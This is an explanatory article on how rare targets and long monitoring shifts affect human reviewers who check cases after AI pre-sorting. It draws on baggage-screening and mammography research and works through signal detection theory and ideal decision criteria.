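# Low-prevalence effects and vigilance decrement when AI pre-filters human review

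## What changes for a human reviewer when AI sorts the cases first?

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and much of the research on it concerns airport baggage and medical scans. An older line of research covers the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a monitoring task goes on. Both now matter in practice because AI often looks at cases before a person does. An AI that clears most cases, or that answers all of them for a person to approve, changes how often that person sees something wrong.

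Airports already use AI in this way. In June 2026 SeeTrue (2026), a maker of screening software, announced a demonstration of its product at Nashville International Airport in Tennessee. The US Transportation Security Administration ran the software at passenger checkpoints, where it automatically detected prohibited items in CT images, according to HSToday's *SeeTrue's AI Screening Software Demonstrated at Nashville International Airport*. The product's name, Image on Alarm Only, roughly describes the screener's new job, which is to look at a bag's image only when the software raises an alarm and let other bags through.

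A knife can now get past this checkpoint in two ways. The software may raise no alarm, so the screener has no chance to catch it. Or the software may raise an alarm that the screener dismisses, after dismissing alarms over harmless objects all morning. For any such arrangement, the question is whether a person can still find the errors that remain.

### Hits, misses and alarms

A target is what the reviewer has to find, such as a weapon, a tumour, or a mistake in an AI's output. Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that contain a target. In a laboratory experiment described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, 20 threats in 40 bags made a prevalence of 50%, and 20 threats in 1,000 bags made 2%. Prevalence can be much lower in real screening. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, put breast cancer at three or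 four cases for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

A reviewer who reports a target that is there scores a hit, and one who says "absent" when it is there makes a miss. The hit rate and the miss rate are shares of the targets, so they add up to 100%. A false alarm is a report of a target in a case that has none, and the false alarm rate is the share of target-free cases that get such a report. (Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity". Psychologists, as Wolfe points out, use that word for something else, so it is best left alone.)

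The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, gives the chance that a particular alarm is right, which none of these rates does. Its counterpart for cleared cases is the false omission rate, the share of those cases that contain a target.

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 mammograms, of which 40 show cancer, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 36 of the cancers and 996 of the 9,960 healthy scans. The flagged pile therefore holds 1,032 scans, and its positive predictive value is about 3.5%, or one cancer in 29 scans. The cleared pile holds 8,968 scans, including 4 cancers, for a false omission rate of about 0.045%, or one in 2,242. Before sorting, the rate was one in 250. Reviewers of the two piles now have very different jobs, because cancers are much more common in the flagged pile than they were before sorting, while someone reading the cleared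 pile could go weeks without seeing one.

Both figures depend heavily on prevalence and are easy to misread as a result. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reported on a mammography AI with a hit rate of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. The false omission rate is 100% minus the negative predictive value, so 5.4% of the scans that this AI called normal contained a cancer. That is more than ten times the share of cancers in an ordinary screening population before any sorting. The test set probably had a far higher share of cancers than a clinic would see, so a clinic should not expect the same 5.4%.

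### Discriminability and the criterion

A reviewer may miss 39% of targets because she is bad at telling them from harmless things, or because she tells them apart well but is reluctant to say "present". We can't tell which from the miss rate alone.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that a target is present. This evidence is noisy. For example, a hair dryer can look like a gun, and a gun lying end-on can be hard to recognize. Targets produce more evidence on average than non-targets, so a graph of the evidence shows two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of case. The reviewer picks a cut-off and says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

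Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted in the same units from the point midway between the peaks. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, a positive c means a lean towards "absent" and a negative c a lean towards "present". Both numbers come from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

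d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point about 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so z(90%) is about 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(10%) is about −1.28. A reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and a c of 0, which means she has no bias towards either answer.

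Here she is again as reviewer A, next to two worse ones:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 61% | 1.13% | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| C | 61% | 39% | 0.56 | 0 |

B and C miss the same share of targets. B can tell targets from non-targets as well as A can, but requires more evidence before reporting one. If B's employer persuades her to report more readily, she can reach A's 90% hit rate, though she will also raise as many false alarms as A. The same advice would be close to useless for C, who would have to flag about three-quarters of the harmless cases to reach 90%. Stanislaw and Todorov recount a similar problem in radiology. In 1949, a president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which puzzled the profession until researchers traced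 part of the disagreement to different criteria for how much evidence was enough.

The formulas keep d′ independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. In baggage screening, prohibited items vary a lot in how hard they are to see, which probably widens the curve for targets. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that d′ fell when professional screeners followed an instruction to report more readily, and they recommend calculating a second measure that allows for unequal curves. The same distortion should raise d′ when screeners become stricter, so d′ could stay flat as targets become rare even if screeners are getting worse at telling targets from harmless items.

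Before weighing the evidence, the reviewer also has to look in the right place. Wolfe describes a classic division of radiologists' misses into three kinds, based on eye tracking: the eyes never land on the tumour, they land on it only briefly, or the radiologist studies it at length and still does not report it. The point at which a searcher gives up and answers "absent" is the quitting threshold. When it is low, reviewers miss targets in places they never looked. d′ and c describe only the final answers, so they do not show where the search stopped.

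### Three ways to put a person behind an AI

At Nashville, human reviewers see only the flagged cases, just as a bank's fraud analyst might open only the payments that software marks as suspicious. This practice is spreading in aviation. Pack (2026) reported in July that Italy's civil aviation authority had certified a Smiths Detection system, with two makes of tray, for alarm-only review at all Italian airports. For checked bags, ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, notes that automated detection already allows some through without a screener seeing the image.

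Breast screening's version is the "rule-out" device. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* motivates it by noting that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all of their screening time on healthy women. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a proposal from Norway under which an AI would read every scan first and pass only those it rates high-risk to a radiologist. Under all of these schemes, the reviewer can reject the AI's false alarms but can't catch its misses, because she never sees those cases.

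In another arrangement, people review the deferred cases, which are those on which the AI's confidence is low. A postal sorting machine does this when it reads most addresses itself and passes illegible handwriting to a clerk. The deferred cases are unclear rather than especially suspicious. A similar scheme in breast screening research is called "decision-referral". *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of trials and simulations, groups it with the schemes in which an AI acts as gatekeeper. In a softer form, the person still decides every case, and the AI withholds its advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians under that rule with clinicians who always got advice and clinicians who got none. Deferral works only as well as the AI's confidence scores, since a sorting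 machine that misreads an address with high confidence sends the letter to the wrong town without a clerk checking it.

In confirmation review, the AI answers every case and a person checks and approves the answers. Examples include a translator correcting machine translation, a programmer approving AI-written code, and a pathologist signing off on an AI's reading of a tissue slide. The reviewer is shown every case, so she has a chance to catch every error. But her targets are now the AI's mistakes, so prevalence equals the AI's error rate. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, prevalence is 1%. If its makers improve it to 999 in 1,000, errors become ten times rarer, and in that respect the reviewer's job gets harder. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), an essay on AI in pathology, raises a longer-term concern that the reviewer may become less able to check the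 system at all.

Real workflows mix these arrangements. A hospital might assign one radiologist instead of two to the scans that an AI rates as low-risk, and tell her the rating. She is then reading a cleared pile, where cancers are extremely rare, while also checking the AI's rating of each scan.

### Rarity, time and reliance

When such a reviewer misses something, people tend to say that she got complacent. That word covers at least three different causes.

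One change is in how rare the targets are. The low-prevalence effect comes from the mix of cases and can occur without a machine or a tired observer. Laboratory work since 2005 has shown that people often miss rare targets, and *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that researchers have replicated the finding many times. To test the effect of rarity, an experimenter shows people the same targets among few harmless cases and then among many, keeping everything else the same.

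The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection over time, even when prevalence stays constant. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes and less often because they can no longer see the faults. It is less clear whether this carries over to scans. Wolfe observes that the classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, which observers could miss if their attention lapsed for a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

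Automation bias, the last of the three, is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the fact that it flagged nothing, instead of searching for oneself. The usual formal definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, distinguishes omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out, from commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that people follow bad advice because they overlook cues that something is wrong or because they think the machine's judgement is better than their own.

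Relying on automation can make people miss more errors even when targets are common and the session is short. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared people prescribing drugs with and without alert software, and found that they missed more prescribing errors when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software. Rarity cannot explain that difference, because the task was of the same kind with and without the software.

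An experiment can separate the effects of rare errors, trust in the AI and time on task, but AI review tends to combine them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. A reliable system makes few errors and people learn to trust it, and by the end of a shift they have been working for hours. If a radiologist late in her shift misses a tumour on a scan that a usually accurate AI has labelled normal, the hospital can't tell from that case alone whether she needed a break, a different mix of scans, or a screen without the label.

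## How often do people miss rare targets, and are professionals immune?

Most laboratory experiments on visual search put a target in half of the images, or in every one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiology researchers first suggested that rarer targets might change how well people search, and psychologists took up the idea in 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment in *Nature*. Volunteers looked for tools in images of overlapping objects, much like X-rays of packed bags. They could look at each image for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

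When tools are rare, volunteers miss a larger share of them, but fewer tools get through in total. At 50% prevalence, 500 out of 1,000 images contain a tool, and the volunteers would miss about 35 of them (7%). At 1% prevalence, only 10 images contain a tool, and they would miss 3 (30%), so each tool is more than four times as likely to be missed.

The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, so at least part of the change was probably that they were less willing to say "present".

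Measuring a miss rate at low prevalence takes a lot of images. Wolfe, looking back on this work, mentions 2,000 trials in the rare condition and a few hundred in the common one. He puts prevalence in the rare condition at 2%, while other accounts of the experiment put it at 1%. At 1% prevalence, even 2,000 images contain only 20 tools, so one extra miss changes the miss rate by five percentage points. Few professionals have time to view that many images, which is the main reason so much of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers.

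In the experiment with guns and knives, volunteers missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 among 40 bags and about 40% when there were 20 among 1,000, Wolfe reports in Scientific American. He left out bombs because untrained people can't spot them. At 50% prevalence, the miss rate was nearly three times the 7% for tools, so how much people miss depends heavily on what they are looking for. But in both experiments, the miss rate rose steeply when targets became rare. The effect also seems to extend beyond still images, since drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

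### Cancers hidden in a hospital's workload

These volunteers were not professional searchers, and missing a knife had no real consequences. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested professionals in a job where misses can harm patients. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the routine screening work of a Boston hospital. The 14 radiologists had between 5 and 30 years of experience. They had agreed to take part, but the test cases carried invented names and dates of birth, and no radiologist reported recognizing one. Each case went to a single radiologist. Because the cases were added slowly, the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

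Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours. This time, half the scans showed cancer, and the readers knew they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the sitting. Their false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the sitting, a difference that could be due to chance.

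The 30% represents 15 missed cancers. In the later sitting, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The cancers were therefore not invisible, although each scan had six readers in that sitting and only one in the clinic. Memory is also an unlikely explanation, because the pattern was the same when the researchers excluded the cases each reader had already read in the clinic. The radiologists missed these cancers even though the scans carried marks from computer-aided detection, software that highlights suspicious spots.

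A more serious problem is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. A radiologist who wrongly reports a cancer in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, while the same mistake in the laboratory harms nobody. Radiologists might therefore report cancer more readily in the laboratory, whatever the prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient's health depends on them. That is a fair point about effort, but it doesn't address how willing radiologists are to report a cancer.

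The formulas for d′ and c give a rough check on what changed. In the sitting, 88% hits and 27% false alarms give a d′ of about 1.79 and a c of about −0.28. In the clinic, 70% hits and 20% false alarms give a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of about 0.16. The radiologists were stricter in the clinic, but they also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. If only their criterion had changed, a 70% hit rate would have come with false alarms on about 10% of the normal scans instead of 20%. With 50 normal scans, that is the difference between five false alarms and ten, so the evidence that they were worse is weak.

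Evans and colleagues explain why nobody has run a cleaner version. Radiologists in a working clinic would notice at once if half of the scans showed cancer. Making cancers rare in the laboratory would require 4,950 healthy scans for 50 cancers at 1% prevalence, and each radiologist would need about 150 hours to read them all at the pace of the three-hour sitting. The researchers suggest a compromise for future studies that would test both groups of radiologists while they do their real jobs. Some test cases would be slipped into screening and others into the follow-up stage, where doctors examine women with a suspicious first result and cancer is much more common.

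In Scientific American, Wolfe suggests from this study that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that radiologists miss in screening. He reasons that the 30% miss rate in the clinic is close to other estimates for breast screening, which run from 20% to 30%, and that more than half of it disappeared when cancers were common. But the researchers picked the 50 cancers for the study, and some came from scans that a radiologist had originally read as normal. Wolfe himself warns against treating the 30% as the hospital's overall miss rate. He also assumes that rarity explains the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory. Half is a reasonable guess at how large the problem could be, but one study with 15 missed cancers can't establish it.

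### Smear tests and a comparison with volunteers

An earlier study avoids the confusion between clinic and laboratory. In 2011 Karla Evans and another group of colleagues tested cytologists, the specialists who look for abnormal cells in cervical smears, in Boston and South Wales. The cytologists judged photographs of cells. In one condition half of the photographs showed an abnormality, and in the other only 2% or 5% did. Misses rose from 17% to 30% in Boston and from 27% to 42% in South Wales. (The two groups saw different photographs, so these figures don't show that Boston's cytologists are better.)

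The smear study was better controlled than the mammography study, because its participants knew in both conditions that they were taking a test, and mistakes had no consequences in either. But it was less realistic. A real smear can contain many thousands of cells, as Wolfe points out, and the cytologist has to find the abnormal ones before judging them. In both studies, professionals missed targets much more often when they were rare, so it is hard to blame the result on the weaknesses of either study.

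| Searchers and targets | Prevalence when rare | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, tools | 1% | 7% | 30% |
| Volunteers, guns and knives | 2% | about 20% | about 40% |
| Cytologists in Boston, abnormal cells | 2% or 5% | 17% | 30% |
| Cytologists in South Wales, abnormal cells | 2% or 5% | 27% | 42% |
| Radiologists, breast cancer | about 1% | 12% | 30% |

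The miss rate rose by 13 to 18 percentage points among the professionals and by 20 to 23 among the volunteers. The table doesn't show whether training gives partial protection, because the targets differed in difficulty and the cytologists' rare condition was not always as rare as the volunteers'. Settling the question would require giving professionals and novices the same images at the same two prevalences.

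### Airport screeners

In 2013, Wolfe and a different team reported on newly trained airport screeners in the United States. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners checked five sets of bags, with banned objects common in the fourth set and rare in the others. They found a larger share of the banned objects in the fourth set than in the first three, and still did better in the fifth, when the objects were rare again.

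The order of the sets makes this result harder to interpret than the others. The screeners had already practised on three sets by the time they reached the fourth, so practice may explain some of their improvement. If only rarity mattered, their detection should have dropped back in the fifth set, but it didn't drop all the way. Wolfe thinks a burst of common targets, with feedback on each answer, has an after-effect, so he considers it a possible remedy. However, practice would produce much the same pattern. Comparing these screeners with a second group that saw only rare targets in all five sets would separate the two explanations.

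These screeners were also new to the job, and experienced ones may search differently. Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues (2012), in *Visual search at the airport*, found that screeners from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) were more accurate than people outside the profession, regardless of how many objects were in the display. RTI International, a research institute that worked with Duke University and the US government on such comparisons, reports that professional screeners also searched more slowly and deliberately than student volunteers.

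Students therefore probably miss more than screeners would on the same bags, so a student miss rate of 30% or 40% is not a good estimate for an airport. But screeners can be more accurate than students and still be affected by rarity. For example, a screener who missed 5% of knives when knives were common and 15% when they were rare would outperform the students in both conditions, but rarity would still have tripled her miss rate.

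### Twenty million bags on a phone

Laboratory studies can test targets that appear once in 100 images, but testing ones that appear once in 1,000 is difficult because participants must search so many harmless images in between. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for 78 illegal items that appear at different frequencies. According to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), the researchers used more than 20 million bag searches from December 2012 to March 2013. An item that appears in 0.1% of 20 million bags appears 20,000 times, far more often than a laboratory could manage.

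Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. Thirty items were "ultra-rare", each appearing in less than 0.15% of bags, and players found these only 27% of the time.

Mitroff and Biggs describe the relation between frequency and detection as logarithmic:

share found ≈ a + b × log(frequency)

Here a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowers its detection rate by the same number of percentage points. If the rate falls 30 points when an item goes from one bag in 100 to one in 1,000, it falls another 30 when the item goes from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The adjusted R² was 0.92, so frequency accounted for roughly 92% of the variation in detection from item to item. The decline must eventually stop because the detection rate can't fall below 0%, but it showed no sign of levelling off within the range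 of frequencies that the game covered.

This is a different kind of rarity from the one in Wolfe's experiments. About half of the bags in the game contained something illegal, so players were used to finding things, but they still missed rare items. Mitroff's explanation is that searchers are sensitive to how often each item turns up and give the rare ones low priority. On this account, an airport screener who finds pocket knives every day could remain good at spotting them but be poor at spotting guns.

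The same could happen in a breast clinic, because some signs of cancer are much rarer than cancer itself. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue that can indicate cancer and appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. A radiologist could miss most cancers with a rare sign and still have an overall miss rate that looks acceptable.

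The game is an imperfect stand-in for an airport. Its players were searching for fun, and the researchers tested no professional screeners, as Smithsonian Magazine pointed out. The items also differed in appearance as well as frequency, so if the rare ones happened to be harder to see, that would explain some of the difference between 27% and 92%. Wolfe's experiments don't have this weakness, because they used the same threats in both conditions. Players' unfamiliarity with the rare items is less of a concern, since the game analysis covered only "elite" players who had already met examples of all 78 items, according to iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening*. Mitroff told the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that his team had replicated the effect several times. The replications make chance an even less likely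 explanation, but they used the same game, so they don't make the result any more applicable to airports.

### Radiologists who seemed unaffected

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory study of radiologists and found that it made no difference to their accuracy. This appears to contradict the mammography study, but whether it does depends largely on what Gur's team measured.

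They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). To calculate it, researchers ask radiologists to rate how confident they are that each image shows something abnormal, then plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off on that scale. The AUC is the chance that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

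Because the AUC averages over all cut-offs, it doesn't depend on which one the radiologist uses. Reviewers A and B in the earlier example had the same d′ and the same AUC of about 0.965, but A missed 10% of targets and B missed 39%. If rarity made a radiologist shift from A's cut-off to B's, many more tumours would be missed, but a study that reported only the AUC would find no effect.

Something like this may have happened in Gur's study. When his team reanalysed the 2003 data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a shift in criterion. Gur's result is still evidence against the idea that rarity makes radiologists worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones, but it doesn't show that they find the same share of tumours when tumours are rare.

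*The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (Reed, Ryan and colleagues) tested whether expecting few abnormalities is enough to change performance. Twenty-two experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the X-rays showed nodules, small spots that can be cancer. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the researchers told one group to expect 9 abnormal images on one occasion and 15 on the other. They told another group to expect 15 and 22, and told a third to expect 15 and then gave it no number. The AUC did not differ significantly.

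This counter-evidence is also weaker than it looks. The real prevalence was 50% throughout, and the lowest prevalence the radiologists were told to expect was 30%, about a hundred times the rate of cancer in breast screening. The study suggests that a radiologist who expects 9 abnormal X-rays in 30 can rank the X-rays as well as one who expects 22, but it doesn't show how she would do after a month of seeing almost no abnormal ones.

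### What covert tests at airports measure

Undercover tests at airports have found far higher miss rates than laboratory studies have. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had beaten checkpoint screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reported that, after another round in 2017, a source familiar with the results agreed that a failure rate of 80% was about right.

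*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a paper about why some people search better than others, uses these figures to introduce the low-prevalence effect, citing miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 30% comes from the Boston mammography study, which had a second condition for comparison. Nobody produced a comparison for the 95% by sending the same weapons through the same checkpoints when weapons were common, so we don't know whether the screeners would have missed 90% of them or 20%.

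Many of the failures may have had little to do with searching images. In one of the 2015 tests, an undercover agent set off a metal detector and a screener patted him down without finding the fake explosive taped to his back. Rarity might make people careless about pat-downs too, but we can't tell from this test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for the US Congress, explains that one of TSA's two testing offices deliberately tests staff, equipment and procedures together. That makes sense for an agency looking for any hole in its defences, but a single pass or fail can't show which part failed. The Department of Homeland Security blamed all three after the 2017 tests. Its inspector general, John Roth, had earlier described the human errors behind such failures as "often a simple failure to follow protocol" (quoted by the Council on Foreign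 Relations).

The failure rates were also published without false alarm rates, so they can't show whether the screeners were bad at recognizing weapons or only reluctant to stop people.

Covert tests have a great advantage over laboratory work because screeners encounter the weapon during an ordinary shift, when they have little reason to expect it. This advantage depends on secrecy, and GAO reports that some testers used to return repeatedly to the same airports, which made screeners more likely to recognize them. A screener who recognizes a tester will presumably look harder, making the checkpoint seem safer than it is. In 2016, GAO also found that the detection rates from an earlier TSA testing programme were unreliable. The newer results are classified, so most of what the public knows about them comes from leaks.

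TSA could still use such tests to study prevalence. It would have to hide the same items in the same way in carry-on bags, send them through some checkpoints several times a day and through others a few times a year, and record the false alarms at both. Its staff ran at least 12,000 covert tests in the 2017 financial year, judging by the number GAO analysed, so the agency probably has enough testers.

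## Why are rare targets missed, and does feedback make it worse?

Covert tests and clinic studies can count misses, but they say little about what rarity changes in the searcher. The leading explanation comes from laboratory work by Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. They treat a search as a cycle of small decisions:

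1. The searcher's attention settles on one item in the image.
2. She decides whether that item is a target. If the evidence exceeds her criterion, she answers "present" and the search is over.
3. If it doesn't, she decides whether to go on. Her readiness to stop grows as she looks, and once it reaches the quitting threshold she answers "absent". Until then, she picks another item and returns to step 2.

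On this account, rarity raises the criterion for calling an item a target, so a searcher who sees a gun end-on is more likely to mistake it for a hair dryer. It also lowers the quitting threshold, so she stops searching with more of the bag unexamined.

Wolfe and Van Wert had people search simulated bags at 98% prevalence. False alarms rose, but "present" answers did not get faster. The rare "absent" answers became much slower, presumably because people who expect a target keep looking for it. These results count against the simpler idea that people miss rare targets because answering "absent" hundreds of times in a row makes them fast and careless. If repetition had that effect, "present" answers should have become faster when nearly every bag contained a target.

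In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" followed the wave, while d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not. They argue that a model in which rarity changes only one overall criterion can't explain this.

Eye tracking supports both parts of the account. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often missed the target because they stopped searching before they had looked at it. But more looking would not prevent every miss, because people also look straight at rare targets and fail to report them, as Drew and Williams (2017) point out in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*.

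The formulas for d′ and c don't separate the two causes cleanly. Suppose reviewer A, who has 90% hits and 10% false alarms, begins to stop searching halfway through every image. If targets and misleading objects are equally likely to be in either half, her rates fall to 45% hits and 5% false alarms. Her d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.52 and her c rises from 0 to 0.89, although she needs no more evidence than before to call something a target. Early stopping can therefore be partly responsible for a rise in c, but it should also lower d′.

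### Pressing the wrong key

Some searchers may see the target and still answer "absent" because they have already started to press the usual key. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested this with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press the Escape key to reverse their previous answer.

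| Prevalence | Missed, no Escape key | Missed with Escape key, before corrections | Missed with Escape key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, searchers who could correct their answers corrected well over half of their misses. Searchers who couldn't seem to have noticed some of their misses too. They slowed down by about 0.16 seconds after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when searchers can correct their answers.

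That goes further than the data. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% in the group with the Escape key. The rise was not statistically significant, but an experiment with ten people and 20 rare tools each could easily miss a real effect. The false alarms also suggest a change in criterion, with people much less willing to say "present" even when they could take back their slips. I estimate from the published rates that this group raised about 8 false alarms on 1,000 tool-free images at 50% prevalence, and about 3 on 9,800 at 2%.

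*The optimal use of computer aided detection* lists several later experiments in which people still missed more targets at low prevalence after the researchers had removed motor errors. These slips of the finger can account for a good part of the effect in a fast task, but not all of it.

How much hasty key presses matter depends on pace. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per image on average, and airport screeners take three to five. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explain many missed tumours. Among people who review AI output, a moderator who approves a decision every few seconds is in roughly the volunteers' position, unlike a lawyer who spends an hour on a draft contract.

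### How many targets should a reviewer miss?

When targets are rare, a stricter criterion is the correct response for some purposes. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimizes the harm from a reviewer's errors.

Measure the evidence, x, from the point midway between the two bell curves. The curve for targets then peaks at +d′/2 and the curve for harmless cases at −d′/2. For two normal curves of equal width, evidence of strength x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless case. If p is the prevalence, reporting a target is worthwhile when

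p × e^(d′x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The left side represents the expected cost of keeping quiet, and the right side the expected cost of speaking up. Moving everything except e^(d′x) to the right gives e^(d′x) > β, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

So β is the odds against a target multiplied by the ratio of the two costs. Taking logarithms gives x > ln(β)/d′, and the ideal criterion is

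c = ln(β)/d′

The miss rate is the share of the target curve below this point, or Φ(c − d′/2). The function Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion of the curve below it.

If a reviewer has a d′ of 2.5 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, then at 50% prevalence β is 1 and ln(1) is 0, so c is 0 and she should miss Φ(−1.25), or about 11% of targets. At 1% prevalence, β is 99 and ln(99) is about 4.60, so c is 1.84 and she should miss Φ(0.59), or about 72%.

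| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal c | Misses | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.92 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 11% | 11% |

A 72% miss rate looks absurd until one counts the errors. In 1,000 cases at 1% prevalence, the ideal reviewer misses about 7 of the 10 targets and raises 1 false alarm, for a total of 8 errors. If she kept the neutral criterion, she would miss only 1 target but raise about 105 false alarms. (Somebody who answered "absent" to everything with her eyes shut would make 10 errors, so counting errors is a poor way to judge a reviewer of rare targets.)

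The effect is therefore rational for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible. Hardly anyone who runs a screening programme has that goal, because a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second scan. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio cancels the odds of 99 to 1, so β returns to 1 and the ideal criterion returns to zero. The disagreement over whether reviewers should become stricter is about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which can't be derived mathematically. Early stopping follows a similar logic, since another second spent on a bag is worth less when the bag is almost certainly harmless.

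People seem to respond to the stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect. It also describes an earlier experiment by Wolfe and others in which participants collected several kinds of target from a display, and the rarer kinds were worth more. Participants went for the most valuable kinds, however rare they were.

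### People compared with the ideal

In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the Escape key, the average hit and false alarm rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 at every prevalence. As prevalence fell from 50% to 10% and then 2%, the criterion, c, rose from 0.59 to 0.99 and 1.37. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the ideal values would be 0, 0.59 and 1.04. The volunteers were too strict at every prevalence, but their criterion rose by only 0.78, compared with 1.04 for the ideal. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and count mistaken keypresses as strictness. The volunteers had also been told it was imperative to miss nothing, which should have made them less strict than the ideal above.

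The Boston radiologists shifted their criterion much less. In the clinic, at about 1% prevalence, they had a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of about 0.16. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the ideal c for that d′ would be about 3.4, which would miss more than 99% of cancers. The criterion they used would be ideal if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems a reasonable view for a radiologist. But the same calculation for the laboratory sitting, where half of the scans showed cancer, gives a ratio of less than two.

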